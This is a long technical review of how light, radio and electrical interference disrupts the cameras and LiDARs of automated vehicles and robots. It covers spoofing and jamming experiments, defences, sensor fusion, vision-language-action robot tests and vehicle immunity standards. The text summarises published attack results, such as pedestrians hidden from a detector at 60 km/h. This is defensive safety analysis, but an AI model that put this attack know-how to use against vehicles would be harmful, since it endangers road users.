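| None | 73% | 80% | 63% |
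| 1° | 50% | 66% | 56% |
| 2° | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 4° | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 8° | 4% | 3% | 0% |

The pedestrians were still in the camera images, but these systems needed LiDAR to confirm or locate them. Frustum-ConvNet uses the camera to choose a region and then searches the LiDAR points in it. AVOD combines image features with point-cloud features. Autoware accepts an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it rejects a correct camera detection when the point cloud is empty.

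Part of the fall could reflect people whom the systems detected but put in the wrong place, because a detection counted only if its position was close enough to the true one. But even when the researchers averaged over stricter and looser matching rules, the systems found only 11%, 2% and 0% of pedestrians with the widest slice missing. The results apply to these three ways of combining sensors, and a vehicle that brakes on a camera detection alone could behave differently.

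### What newer sensors changed

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine LiDARs and found that results from one of them, the VLP-16, often did not hold for the others. The VLP-16 was the only sensor on which they could draw a false object of their choice point by point. Several newer sensors had features that prevented this, which manufacturers had added mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

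Timing randomisation varies when the sensor sends each pulse, so an attacker can't predict the timing and false points land at scattered distances. In simulations with detectors trained on KITTI, attempts to insert false cars succeeded in at least 80% of cases without randomisation and in 16% to 34% on average with it. Randomisation was much less effective against attacks that remove real points, because an attacker can flood the receiver with light without predicting the timing. On one sensor with randomised timing, flooding removed about 80% of the points in the affected area.

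Pulse fingerprinting gives each pulse a pattern that the receiver checks in the echo. Flooding removed only 2% of the points on the fingerprinted sensor in the study, because the random light happened to match the pattern there. The researchers simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, with the interference starting between 10 and 20 metres away. The car crashed in all ten trials with randomised timing alone whenever the interference started at 17 metres or more, but in none of 70 trials with fingerprinting. The detector still missed the stationary car at times, but probably not often enough for the tracker to lose it.

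A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would reduce the sensor's range. Eye safety restricts how much light the sensor can send out, so each pulse in a pattern of *N* pulses gets 1/*N* of the energy, and the range falls to roughly 1/√*N* of its original value. A 100-metre range would shrink to about 71 metres with two pulses and 50 metres with four.

Fingerprinting protected sensors less well in later tests. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested three fingerprinted sensors in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The earlier flooding method was enough to remove the points from one sensor. An improved method removed all the points in the affected area from another, and 96% from the sensor that had done so well in 2023. In a stationary outdoor test with that last sensor, the detector missed a real car 12 metres away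 98% of the time over 15 seconds. A buyer therefore can't treat fingerprinting as a guarantee, and needs test results for the particular sensor.

### A pedestrian and a car at driving speed

Until 2024, the removal experiments had not settled whether an attacker could keep up the effect on a vehicle at normal speed. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Practical LiDAR Spoofing Attack against Vehicles Driving at Cruising Speeds*, with a person standing a metre to the side of a car's path. A human driver approached from about 40 metres away in a car with a LiDAR on its roof. At 35 km/h, the detector missed the person in 92.9% of frames. At distances of more than 10 metres, it missed them in every frame, although some of their points remained. The stopping distance at 35 km/h is about 19 metres.

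The interference was less effective within 10 metres, partly because the LiDAR records many more points from a nearby person. But a car that detected a pedestrian only at that distance would already be too close to stop. The researchers did not report how often the detector missed the person without interference.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did report this in their later study, in which the pedestrian stood 2 metres from the driving lane. They drove at up to 60 km/h and started the interference when the car was about 110 metres from the source. They tested two newer sensors, one with randomised timing and one with fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The results under interference come from the drives at 60 km/h.

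| Distance to the pedestrian | Randomised timing, no interference | Randomised timing, interference | Fingerprinting, no interference | Fingerprinting, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
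| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The results for the sensor with randomised timing are strong evidence that interference can hide a pedestrian for long enough to endanger them. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to get from 70 to 20 metres away from the pedestrian, and the detector missed the pedestrian almost continuously during that time. The paper gives the braking distance at this speed as 20 metres, excluding reaction time. The interference was no less effective at higher speeds.

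For the fingerprinted sensor, interference had a clear effect only beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without interference. Within 10 metres, it missed the pedestrian less often with interference, which suggests that the drives differed in some other way. The paper attributes the weaker effect at close range to gaps in the interference, but the detector's high miss rate without interference makes it hard to judge how much protection the fingerprinting gave. The fingerprinted sensor also used Apollo's detector, while the one with randomised timing used its manufacturer's own, which may explain part of the difference in their performance without interference.

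A person drove the car in these tests, so they don't show how an automated vehicle would have reacted. The researchers tested that separately with a small vehicle controlled by Autoware and fitted with an older LiDAR. Without interference, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but with interference it failed to detect the car and hit it at 5 km/h, a speed limit the researchers had set to avoid damage. In another test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a false wall, and it didn't move again while the interference lasted. In the public experiments, therefore, a pedestrian went undetected at 60 km/h and an automated vehicle crashed at 5 km/h, but no test combined the two.

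Commercial driverless cars may have protections that the researchers could not examine. Before publishing, the researchers informed companies that use LiDAR in automated vehicles. They recommend that vehicles check whether the LiDAR is working and slow down if it isn't.

### Finding the gap or recovering the true echoes

Software can sometimes detect that points are missing. Cao and colleagues proposed checking each scan for any angular slice wider than one degree that contains no points. In recordings from their own sensor, the check flagged all 611 scans with interference and none of the 75 normal ones. On about 7,480 normal scenes from KITTI, it was correct 99.98% of the time. At ten scans a second, that error rate would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes, although the estimate rests on only one or two errors. Because the check relies on an empty gap, it would not detect flooding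 that fills the area with random points.

A defence against false objects can make it easier to hide real ones. Cao and colleagues tested CARLO, a program that removes detections with suspicious patterns of points. When a pedestrian had lost most of their points, CARLO sometimes classified the remaining points as a false object and deleted the detection. With CARLO running, an attacker had to remove points from a slice of the scan averaging 2.7 degrees wide to hide a pedestrian, compared with 3.3 degrees without it.

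Data from a jammed LiDAR may still contain the true echo. Before a LiDAR reports a point, it records how the returning light rises and falls over time, then keeps the peak it selects and discards the rest. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, trained a neural network called PULSAR-Net to use the full record. Many newer LiDARs take several measurements at once. Light from an outside source produces the same pattern in all these measurements, while true echoes differ because each pulse hits a different part of the scene. The network uses this difference to find and mask the false peaks, and the software then takes the strongest remaining peak.

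The researchers worked with a major manufacturer to build a LiDAR that could output the full record, and tested it on real vehicles. Interference reduced the detectors' scores almost to zero. With PULSAR-Net, the best detector recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. These results are encouraging because the network had trained only on simulated interference. But the researchers did not test it on people, who return fewer points than vehicles and may be harder to recover. PULSAR-Net also can't be added to an ordinary LiDAR that discards the full record.

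### Radio energy in the sensor's electronics

In *EMI-LiDAR*, Bhupathiraju, Sheldon and colleagues (2023) exposed a VLP-16 LiDAR to electromagnetic interference and found that the points it recorded moved. Flat surfaces appeared wavy in some tests, and the points scattered at random in others. The researchers think the interference added voltage to the circuit that times the echoes, making it register them at the wrong moment.

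They added these distortions to KITTI recordings and tested three detectors, which then classified less than 50% of objects correctly. They also tested two systems that combine LiDAR with a camera, using 500 pedestrians, 500 cyclists and 500 cars, and both systems became worse at detecting and classifying objects. They had limited the strength of the physical interference for safety, so they simulated stronger effects by extrapolating the trend. The largest falls in performance therefore depend on that trend continuing.

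Bhupathiraju and colleagues also placed a real pedestrian 2, 4 and 6 metres from the LiDAR and gradually increased the interference. They measured how much the detector's box overlapped the person's true position. Overlap is a useful measure of displacement, but a low value can mean that the detector either missed the person or put them in the wrong place.

In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial LiDARs, including two of a type already used in production vehicles. They placed the interference source 30 centimetres away and found three effects.

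| Part of the LiDAR | Effect | Sensors affected |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving circuit | Distances wrong by a few centimetres, or up to 10 cm in one test | 4 of 5 |
| Receiving circuit, or sensors that monitor temperature and voltage | Points missing or more than a metre out of place | 5 of 5 |
| Mechanism that steers the laser | Complete shutdown | 2 of 5 |

An error of 10 centimetres hardly affects when a car should brake, but it can distort the outline that a detector uses to recognise a person. Missing points are more serious. The interference could erase the whole point cloud on two of the sensors, but only part of it on the other three.

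Jin and colleagues traced the missing points to two causes. At some settings, the points came back gradually as the team reduced the interference, which suggests that it had been swamping the receiver. At others, the points came back all at once. There, the interference had corrupted the LiDAR's monitoring sensors, making a temperature reading that should have been about 40°C swing between −200°C and 150°C. A safety function meant to handle faults then treated good measurements as invalid and removed them.

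The shutdown also started with a false reading. The speed reading on one rotating LiDAR dropped from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the LiDAR switched itself off and stayed off until someone restarted it. A shutdown may be less dangerous than missing points, because a vehicle can easily detect that the data have stopped. If the LiDAR keeps sending a point cloud with a person missing, the vehicle has to check the point cloud's content or the sensor's diagnostic readings to detect the fault.

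In a separate test, Jin and colleagues hid an object from a detector with the interference source 5 metres away. They note that radio interference needs less precise aim than light. In their tests of five detection systems, three of which also used a camera, the smaller distance errors reduced performance.

These experiments are better evidence about production vehicles than the camera experiments with hobby kits. Jin and colleagues write that LiDARs go through strict EMC testing and are shielded, yet interference affected all five. But in the main comparison, the sensors stood close to a strong source. In a vehicle, the bodywork may give a LiDAR more protection, or the LiDAR may pick up energy through its cables.

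### When LiDARs disturb each other

Vehicles and robots can accidentally interfere with each other's LiDARs, because many use laser light of the same wavelength. A pulse from another machine can add a false point or replace a real one.

Manufacturers developed timing randomisation and fingerprinting to deal with interference between LiDARs, so they clearly take the problem seriously. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues note that LiDARs have trouble scanning the same area at the same time, which limits the benefit of fitting several to one vehicle. Neither they nor Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured how often LiDARs disturb each other in traffic or how often this makes a detector miss a person.

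The deliberate tests flooded the receiver with far more light than a passing LiDAR would normally send into it, so a fingerprinted sensor that lost only 2% of its points to flooding should lose very few to a passing LiDAR. Randomised timing still lets in the other sensor's light, but it makes the false points appear at a different distance each time, so they are unlikely to form a stable object. A few stray points should rarely hide a nearby person, but they could matter more for someone 40 metres away who returns only four points.

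The risk of interference should grow with the number of machines in one place, so it should be higher in a warehouse full of similar robots than on a quiet road. The operator could check for it as they would for interference from loud machinery, by comparing one robot's recordings of a person with the other robots off and on. Counting the LiDAR points on the person would reveal a loss even if the detector still recognised the person.

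## From corrupted sensor data to a dangerous movement

Most experiments on cameras and LiDAR measure only the detector's output. A detection error endangers someone only if it gets through tracking, sensor fusion and planning and changes how the machine moves. Each of these stages can correct the error, pass it on or make it worse.

### How later stages handle a missing person

When the detector loses a pedestrian, the tracker usually assumes that their speed and direction stay the same. This works for a short gap but becomes less reliable as the gap lengthens. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb when the gap begins and steps into the road half a second later. The tracker still places them on the pavement, so nothing prompts the planner to brake. If they had been walking towards the road and then stopped, the tracker would place them in the car's path, and the car might brake unnecessarily.

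A tracker can also lose an object that the detector finds in every frame. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues ran recorded street scenes through published detection, tracking and prediction software and switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, dropped the original car and its history. The new track was still too short for the prediction software to use. A pedestrian whose label changed from "person" to "cyclist" could disappear from the predictions in the same way if the tracker handles those two types separately.

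Prediction can make a distant detection error urgent. A falsely detected pedestrian on the pavement 30 metres ahead is no reason to brake, but the car may brake if its prediction module predicts that the pedestrian will walk into the road.

Complete driving systems have safeguards that research set-ups often leave out. Apollo, for example, smooths each object's path before predicting its movement, and may skip the prediction if the object is barely moving. Small jumps in a parked car's measured position are therefore less likely to look like the car pulling out. An experiment that connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor without these safeguards can overstate the danger.

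Zhang and colleagues conclude that losing a nearby object ahead can lead directly to a collision, whereas a delay or a wrong prediction does so only in particular situations.

### Which steps researchers have demonstrated

For each type of attack, Zhang and colleagues drew the path from the interference to its physical result and noted the conditions for each step. Two specialists drew each path separately, then settled their differences. The paths are expert judgements about what an attack needs to succeed and don't include probabilities. Sensor fusion is the least tested step. Of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (the vehicle's estimate of its own position), researchers had tested only four against fusion.

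The evidence becomes weaker towards the end of the chain:

| Step | Strongest evidence | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Interference changes the sensor's data | Physical tests on cameras, LiDARs and motion sensors | That everyday sources are strong enough |
| The detector misses a person | LiDAR tests in a car at up to 60 km/h | That commercial detectors do as badly |
| The tracker loses the person | A hovering drone that lost or switched its target | That a car's tracker fails in the same way |
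| Fusion loses the person | Recordings with LiDAR points deleted | That commercial vehicles combine sensors in the same way |
| The machine moves dangerously | A small automated vehicle that hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h | That a full-sized car at normal speed would hit a person |

### When a second sensor helps

The common argument that a vehicle with several sensors is safe because they are unlikely to fail together holds only if their failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a person in 1% of encounters. If the misses are independent, both miss the person in 0.01% of encounters, or one in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes both miss, and the rest are independent, the figure rises to about 0.11%, or one in 925.

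Sensors can share such causes even when they work on different principles. Fog degrades both camera and LiDAR data, and electrical noise on a shared power supply could reach both sensors. In software, an error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position shifts all the detected objects together, so comparing the sensors won't reveal it. Zhang and colleagues shifted one vehicle's estimated position by less than a metre in a recorded scene, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the first.

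Fusion also needs the sensors' data to come from the same moment. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a widely used fusion network failed to detect a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Both sensors had recorded the scene correctly, but the network combined data from two different moments.

Even with independent sensors, the system needs a rule for when they disagree. The table compares three rules, assuming that each sensor misses 5% of people and falsely reports a person 1% of the time. In the last column, interference has made one sensor miss everyone.

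| Report a person when | People missed | False reports | People missed with one sensor blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects one | 0.25% | 2% | 5% |
| Both of two sensors detect one | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Two of three sensors detect one | 0.7% | 0.03% | 9.75% |

A system that requires both sensors to agree has very few false alarms, but interference with either sensor can hide everyone. Autoware's fusion used such a rule, so it could reject a correct camera detection when the LiDAR points were missing. Accepting a detection from either sensor protects people better but causes more needless braking. A planner can also respond in stages, slowing down when one sensor detects a person and braking hard when a second confirms it.

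### Two or three LiDARs instead of one

*Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tested redundancy in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a vehicle in Tokyo's Shinjuku district. The researchers gave the vehicle one, two or three LiDARs on its roof and generated 3,115 scenes. Autoware merged the point clouds before running its detector, so points from a working sensor could fill the gaps left by a disturbed one.

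The researchers simulated two attacks on the central LiDAR. One moved some of an object's points behind the object, and the other removed every point in a slice of the scan. They defined the success rate as the share of previously detected objects that the attack hid. For pedestrians, adding one or two LiDARs reduced the first attack's success rate to zero. Compared with a single LiDAR, one extra LiDAR reduced the second attack's success rate by about 55%, and two reduced it by about 75%.

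The pedestrian results are weak evidence because, with a single LiDAR, the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack, so the success rate for that set-up depends on those few. Lee and colleagues think the detector, trained on real recordings, adapted poorly to the simulated pedestrian, and they draw no strong conclusion about people. The vehicle results are more convincing. Under the strongest version of the first attack, the detector found about 30% of vehicles with one LiDAR and more than 99% with two or three.

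The researchers also disturbed only one sensor and left the others working normally, which is the case where redundancy should help most. The additional LiDARs were the same model as the first and at most about half a metre away, so a real disturbance could affect all of them. False points from one sensor also stay in the merged point cloud, where they could still make the system detect a person who is not there. The researchers did not test whether the vehicle would have braked.

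### Radar and thermal cameras as backups

A backup sensor that works on a different physical principle should share fewer weaknesses with the main sensor. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the reflections to measure distance and speed. It works in the dark, and glare doesn't affect it. But a person reflects much less radio energy than a car, and many radars give only a coarse outline, so radar is generally better at detecting an object than at recognising it as a person. Someone standing still can be especially hard to separate from the background.

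Interference can also disrupt radar. A survey by Zhang and colleagues describes published attacks that create false objects, shift real ones or hide them. Hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to overwhelm the radar's receiver, which becomes harder with distance. When tracing how these attacks could lead to a crash, Zhang and colleagues assume a vehicle that relies on radar alone, so the survey doesn't show how well radar would work as a backup for a disturbed camera.

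Thermal cameras record heat from people and objects, so they can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road or beside dazzling headlights. People stand out less on a hot day, when they may be about as warm as the road behind them. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so a thermal camera doesn't work behind a normal windscreen. Zhang and colleagues do not include thermal cameras in their survey. A thermal camera's electronics and cables could also pick up radio energy, so it needs its own immunity test. The case for either backup is based mainly on physics, and a buyer should ask for results from tests with people in view and the main camera disturbed.

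### Robots that run on one learned model

The survey of vehicle attacks doesn't cover machines in which a single learned model, such as a VLA model, turns camera images into motor commands without a separate list of objects. Lu and colleagues studied four such models in *Phantom Menace*, released in November 2025 and published at AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026.

They simulated six disturbances to the cameras and two to the microphone that receives spoken instructions. The models had to move objects in LIBERO, a widely used robot simulator. They then disturbed the sensors of a real robot arm that was picking up and placing blocks. In the table, each percentage is the average success rate over four sets of simulated tasks, with the camera disturbances at their strongest. The second figure is the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm.

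| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 | 97%, 8 | 94%, 10 | 86%, 10 |
| Laser glare | 0%, 0 | 48%, 0 | 53%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| Projected image | 39%, 0 | 93%, 1 | 91%, 1 | 84%, 0 |
| Stripes from radio energy | 46%, 0 | 96%, 0 | 93%, 6 | 84%, 0 |
| Picture cut and wrongly joined | 2%, 0 | 66%, 0 | 76%, 0 | 76%, 0 |
| Stripes from laser light | 6%, 0 | 83%, 0 | 76%, 3 | 78%, 0 |
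| Blur from ultrasound | 0%, 0 | 45%, 0 | 61%, 1 | 68%, 0 |
| Noise that drowns out the instruction | 0%, 0 | 62%, 7 | 18%, 0 | 38%, 3 |
| False spoken instruction | 47%, 3 | 2%, 0 | 78%, 9 | 86%, 9 |

Lu and colleagues report strong agreement between the simulated and physical results. Camera interference can stop these models from working in both settings, but the results differ on which models withstand it. In the simulator, pi0-fast coped with most of the six camera disturbances, but on the real arm it failed every trial with each of them. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%, which is still far below the simulated rates. The simulator therefore poorly predicts how well a particular model will cope with real interference.

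Success depended heavily on the type of task. With strong blur, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 91% of the tasks in which identical objects were in different places, but only 9% of those that involved handling different kinds of object and 10% of long tasks with several stages. Losing the spoken instruction mattered most when the scene was always the same and only the goal changed, because the image then didn't show what the goal was.

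Some of the apparent robustness in the simulator may come from memorisation. Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have learned which movements go with which scene and instruction. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, discuss a more general criticism of LIBERO, that its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, so a high score may reflect memorisation. A robot that has memorised a task could finish it with a badly damaged image, but the memorised movement would not help it avoid a person who has just reached into its workspace.

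The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which about 30% of the training data contained simulated camera interference. With moderate blur, OpenVLA-OFT's success in the long tasks rose from 36% to 92%. OpenVLA improved from 0% to 67% in the tasks with different objects, but still failed every long task when the picture was cut and wrongly joined. On undisturbed images, no model's average success fell by more than about three percentage points. This defence is promising, but the researchers trained and tested the models on the same six kinds of simulated interference and report no physical test of the retrained models. That is a serious gap because the simulator poorly predicted the results on the real arm.

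### A failed task and an injured person

*Phantom Menace* measures whether a robot completed its task, not whether it would have hurt someone. In the simulator, the false spoken instruction was an order not to move. A robot that obeyed it would fail the task, although standing still is usually safest for a person beside it. A robot that hit someone on the way but still placed its block correctly would count as a success.

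In physical tests, Lu and colleagues saw arms move erratically and collide with their surroundings, and grippers open and drop objects. These movements could injure people. But the researchers did not place a person or a test dummy near the arm, and they give no rates for the different kinds of failure, so the study provides no estimate of the risk of injury.

Li and colleagues describe two measures that come closer: the collision rate and the safety violation rate, which is the share of trials with at least one forbidden action. Neither is enough to estimate injury; the collision rate, for example, counts a light touch and a hard blow equally. AgentSafe, a set of simulated tests in their survey, includes hazards to people, but these come from dangerous instructions, not from disturbed sensors. To measure the danger from interference, researchers would need to record how often the robot hits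 a person-sized target, how hard and on which part of the body, with and without the disturbance.

### How a wrong movement changes the next view

A robot arm with a camera on its wrist changes its own view whenever it moves. If interference makes the arm reach too far to the left, the camera takes its next picture from the wrong place, and that picture may look unlike anything in the model's training data. The model then has to choose the next movement from an unfamiliar view, even if the interference has stopped. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loop can turn small errors into large ones over a long task.

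A simple model shows the range of outcomes. Let *e* be the arm's position error after each step, *d* the new error that interference adds, and *r* the factor by which the existing error grows or shrinks:

*e*ₙ₊₁ = *r* × *e*ₙ + *d*

Suppose *d* is 1 millimetre. If the robot corrects a tenth of its existing error at each step, *r* is 0.9 and the total error never exceeds 10 millimetres. If the unfamiliar views make the error grow by a tenth at each step, *r* is 1.1 and the arm is about 16 centimetres off after 30 steps. The interference is the same in both cases, so a test on single images could not reveal the difference between the two robots.

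Many VLA models also plan several movements from one picture, which makes the motion smoother. A corrupted picture can then affect all of those movements before the model uses a new picture.

The loop can also help the person, because a missed pedestrian becomes easier to detect as the car approaches, though perhaps too late for the car to stop.

### A car, an industrial arm and a humanoid

The same corrupted image can have very different consequences in different machines. A car that misses a pedestrian may reach them within a second or two. The best protection is a second sensor that can trigger the brakes on its own. A car with only cameras lacks this protection if the same glare or electrical noise can affect all of them.

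An industrial arm can injure or kill a worker, and Li and colleagues conclude that a VLA model should control one only under a certified safety system. Such a system may include a laser scanner that monitors the floor around the arm and slows or stops the arm when anything enters. The scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, and its stop signal doesn't pass through the learned model. Interference with the arm's camera might make the arm drop a part or reach for the wrong place, but the scanner can still stop it when someone approaches. This protection works only if the scanner keeps working while the camera is disturbed. It also doesn't protect people from parts thrown beyond the monitored area, or a worker who shares the space with the moving arm and relies on limits to its speed and force.

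A mobile robot or humanoid may use the same camera images to navigate, handle objects and avoid people. If one learned model does all three, a corrupted image can affect them all at once, and the model may not produce a list of detected objects that could be checked to see whether it missed a person. These robots may also work in homes and public places, where the people around them can include children, frail adults and untrained strangers, as Li and colleagues point out.

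A second program that monitors the robot is a backup only if it has its own source of information. Liu and colleagues warn that a monitor may repeat the robot's mistake if both use the same model or the same corrupted data. According to Li and colleagues, monitors based on large vision-language models are also slow, checking the scene only about once a second. A robot walking at 1 metre per second covers a metre between checks.

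Simpler controllers can correct a movement dozens of times a second. Some keep the robot a set distance from obstacles, but they need the obstacles' positions, so they can't protect a person who is missing from the data. Others make the arm yield when it meets unexpected resistance. These work without a camera and can soften a collision, but they act only after the robot has touched someone. They also offer little protection to a person beneath a falling humanoid.

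## How electromagnetic immunity is tested today

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, UN Regulation No. 10 requires laboratories to test whether radio energy disrupts a new car model's electronics before the model can go on sale. The regulation covers road vehicles from mopeds to trucks, as well as trailers and tractors, but not robots. The test methods come from two series of international standards, ISO 11451 for whole vehicles and ISO 11452 for individual components. The United States does not apply the regulation, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

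### A vehicle test from start to finish

The manufacturer first writes a test plan with a technical service, a laboratory appointed by a country's approval authority. *UN Regulation No. 10* (2019) requires the plan to state at least how the vehicle will operate, which functions the laboratory will activate, which it will monitor, what counts as a failure, and which radio signals the vehicle transmits intentionally. These choices limit what the test can reveal. For example, if the plan leaves out pedestrian detection, the laboratory will not activate it or notice if it fails.

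The manufacturer and the approval authority also choose a vehicle to represent the type. Vehicles belong to the same type if they are essentially alike in features such as the engine compartment, the layout of the electronics and wiring, and the main material of the body. One test can therefore cover many versions of a model.

Laboratory staff calibrate the field before the vehicle enters the chamber. At each frequency, they increase the power to the antenna until a probe at a fixed reference point measures the required field strength, and they record that power. They then apply the same power with the vehicle in place. A measurement beside the vehicle would be less reliable, because the metal body reflects the waves and makes the field vary from spot to spot. The stated field strength therefore describes the empty chamber, and the field at a camera behind the windscreen may be stronger or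 weaker.

The test chamber has metal walls, which keep broadcasts out and the test field in. Material on the walls and ceiling absorbs the waves so they don't reflect. The vehicle stands on rollers and normally drives its wheels at a steady 50 km/h, or 25 km/h for mopeds. A laboratory without rollers can raise the vehicle on insulated stands. For vehicles more than 12 metres long, 2.6 metres wide or 4 metres high, the laboratory induces current in the cables instead of exposing the whole vehicle to a field.

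In the 2019 text, the test runs from 20 to 2,000 MHz, which includes FM radio, two-way radios and many mobile phone bands. The field must reach 30 volts per metre over more than 90% of that range and at least 25 volts per metre everywhere. For comparison, international guidelines limit the public's exposure to about 28 volts per metre in the lower part of the range. The ISO standard for whole vehicles covers a wider range, from 10 kHz to 18 GHz, and its users set the required field strength.

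Staff step through the range one frequency at a time and hold each for a set period, called the dwell time. ISO 11451-1, the general part of the vehicle standard, sets a minimum of one second, or longer if the function needs more time to respond. Testing 120 frequencies for one second each would expose the vehicle for two minutes in total. If a fault takes three seconds to appear, the total exposure would have to be six minutes.

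The strength of the field also varies during each dwell time, because a varying wave can upset circuits that tolerate a steady one. Up to 800 MHz, the strength rises and falls a thousand times a second with a depth of 80%. Above that, the field comes in short pulses like those of an older mobile phone. The peaks may be no higher than those of the steady wave used for calibration, so the average is lower. With a modulation depth of *m* = 0.8, the average power is:

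(1 + *m*²/2) / (1 + *m*)² ≈ 0.41

A vehicle that passes at 30 volts per metre was exposed to that strength only at the field's peaks. The field's average power was 41% of that of a steady field at 30 volts per metre.

*Methodology to Validate the Radiated Immunity of Sophisticated Automotive Autonomous Systems* (2025), from the carmaker Stellantis and the French research institute IRSEEM, describes the rest of the procedure. An antenna stands in front of the vehicle. At each frequency, the tester raises the field strength and checks for errors on the dashboard or in moving parts such as the brakes, which can be monitored by camera or through the vehicle's diagnostic connection. If something malfunctions, the tester searches more finely for the weakest field that causes the fault, called the threshold, and identifies the component responsible before moving to the next frequency.

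Approval requires only a pass at the set level, but the level at which a function fails shows its margin. A function that first fails at 33 volts per metre passes a test at 30 volts per metre with a margin of only 3.

One fault can hide another. In an example from the same engineers, two control units fail in the same frequency band at different field strengths. The tester finds only the more sensitive unit, which goes back to its supplier. The other unit's weakness appears when the tester repeats the test with the improved unit.

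### Traffic signs on a screen

A camera facing a chamber wall has nothing to recognise, so the tester has to supply a scene. Stellantis and IRSEEM give the example of a system that reads speed limit signs. The vehicle stands on rollers facing a white screen. A projector shows a series of speed limits on the screen, and the tester compares them with those on the dashboard. If the projector shows 70 and the dashboard shows 50 or nothing, the system has malfunctioned.

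This small set-up tests the whole chain from the lens to the dashboard, with every part in its normal position in the vehicle. A fault anywhere in the chain can change the displayed number. The tester doesn't need the camera's data or the detector's scores, which a supplier may keep confidential.

The dashboard gives less information than the detector's own output would. It shows a number but not the detector's confidence in it, and a display that keeps the last sign until a new one appears could hide a brief failure. The result also applies only to signs, which are flat and have fixed designs, so a projection can reproduce them well.

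The method becomes harder when a function relies on several sensors. If a projector shows a car ahead but the radar receives no matching echo, the vehicle may respond to the conflicting data by switching the function off for safety, so the tester can no longer test it. To prevent this, the laboratory has to give every sensor a matching scene at the same time, and the engineers know of no equipment that can do this for all the sensors on a modern vehicle. They propose testing each component in the vehicle with special software instead.

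Testing one function at a time also repeats a lot of work, because functions share components. In a simplified example with six functions and six control units, one unit is part of four functions, so the laboratory tests it four times.

### Component tests on a bench

Suppliers test a camera or control unit long before the vehicle is finished. Under ISO 11452, the component sits on a metal-topped bench, and a test cable connects it to equipment that simulates the rest of the vehicle.

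| | Vehicle test (ISO 11451) | Component test (ISO 11452) |
|---|---|---|
| Test object | Complete vehicle | One component, or a few connected ones |
| Cables | The vehicle's own, in their normal positions | A test cable in a set position |
| Bodywork | Present, so it can shield or reflect | Absent |
| Disturbances in UN approval, when not charging | Radio fields | Radio fields, and pulses on the power supply |
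| What the tester learns | Whether a complete function works | Whether one component works |

A component that passes on the bench may still fail in the vehicle, where the cables and bodywork change how much energy reaches it. The advantage of the bench is that an engineer can record a camera's picture directly and see a damaged row that would never change anything on the dashboard.

UN Regulation No. 10 lets the manufacturer choose from several methods of exposing a component to electromagnetic interference. The table gives the level the regulation requires for each method over more than 90% of the range from 20 to 2,000 MHz. Over the rest of the range, the minimum is about 17% lower for each method.

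| Method | How the energy reaches the component | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Free field | From an antenna in an absorbing chamber | 30 volts per metre |
| TEM cell | Through an even field inside a metal enclosure | 75 volts per metre |
| Narrow stripline | Through the cable, which runs between two metal plates 150 mm apart | 60 volts per metre |
| Wide stripline | Through the component and cable, between plates 800 mm apart | 15 volts per metre |
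| Bulk current injection | Through a clamp that induces current in the cable | 60 milliamps |

The levels differ because each method exposes different parts of the component and its wiring, so a higher number doesn't mean a harder test. Bulk current injection most resembles the camera experiments by Jiang and colleagues, in which the interference entered through the image cable. A camera approved using another method may have had much less current in its cable. To compare two cameras, a buyer needs to know the method as well as the level.

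Many carmakers set stricter immunity requirements for their suppliers than those in the UN rules, often 100 volts per metre or more for important components. These requirements are mostly confidential, so a component may withstand more interference than its approval certificate shows.

### Performance classes and who decides what is acceptable

A component's reaction to a disturbance can range from a slight error to permanent damage, and engineers sort these reactions into performance status classes. UN Regulation No. 10 uses classes A to D for tests with pulses on the power supply, although the underlying scale continues to E. The table shows which class is acceptable under the Regulation for each kind of pulse when a component serves an important safety function.

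| Class | What happens to the function | Where the Regulation accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works normally during and after the disturbance | Fast bursts from switches |
| B | Keeps working but goes outside its tolerances, then recovers on its own | Brief spikes from neighbouring equipment, and the voltage dip at engine start if the component has to work then |
| C | Stops working properly, then recovers on its own | Pulses from disconnected equipment or from motors that are running down, and the dip at engine start for other components |
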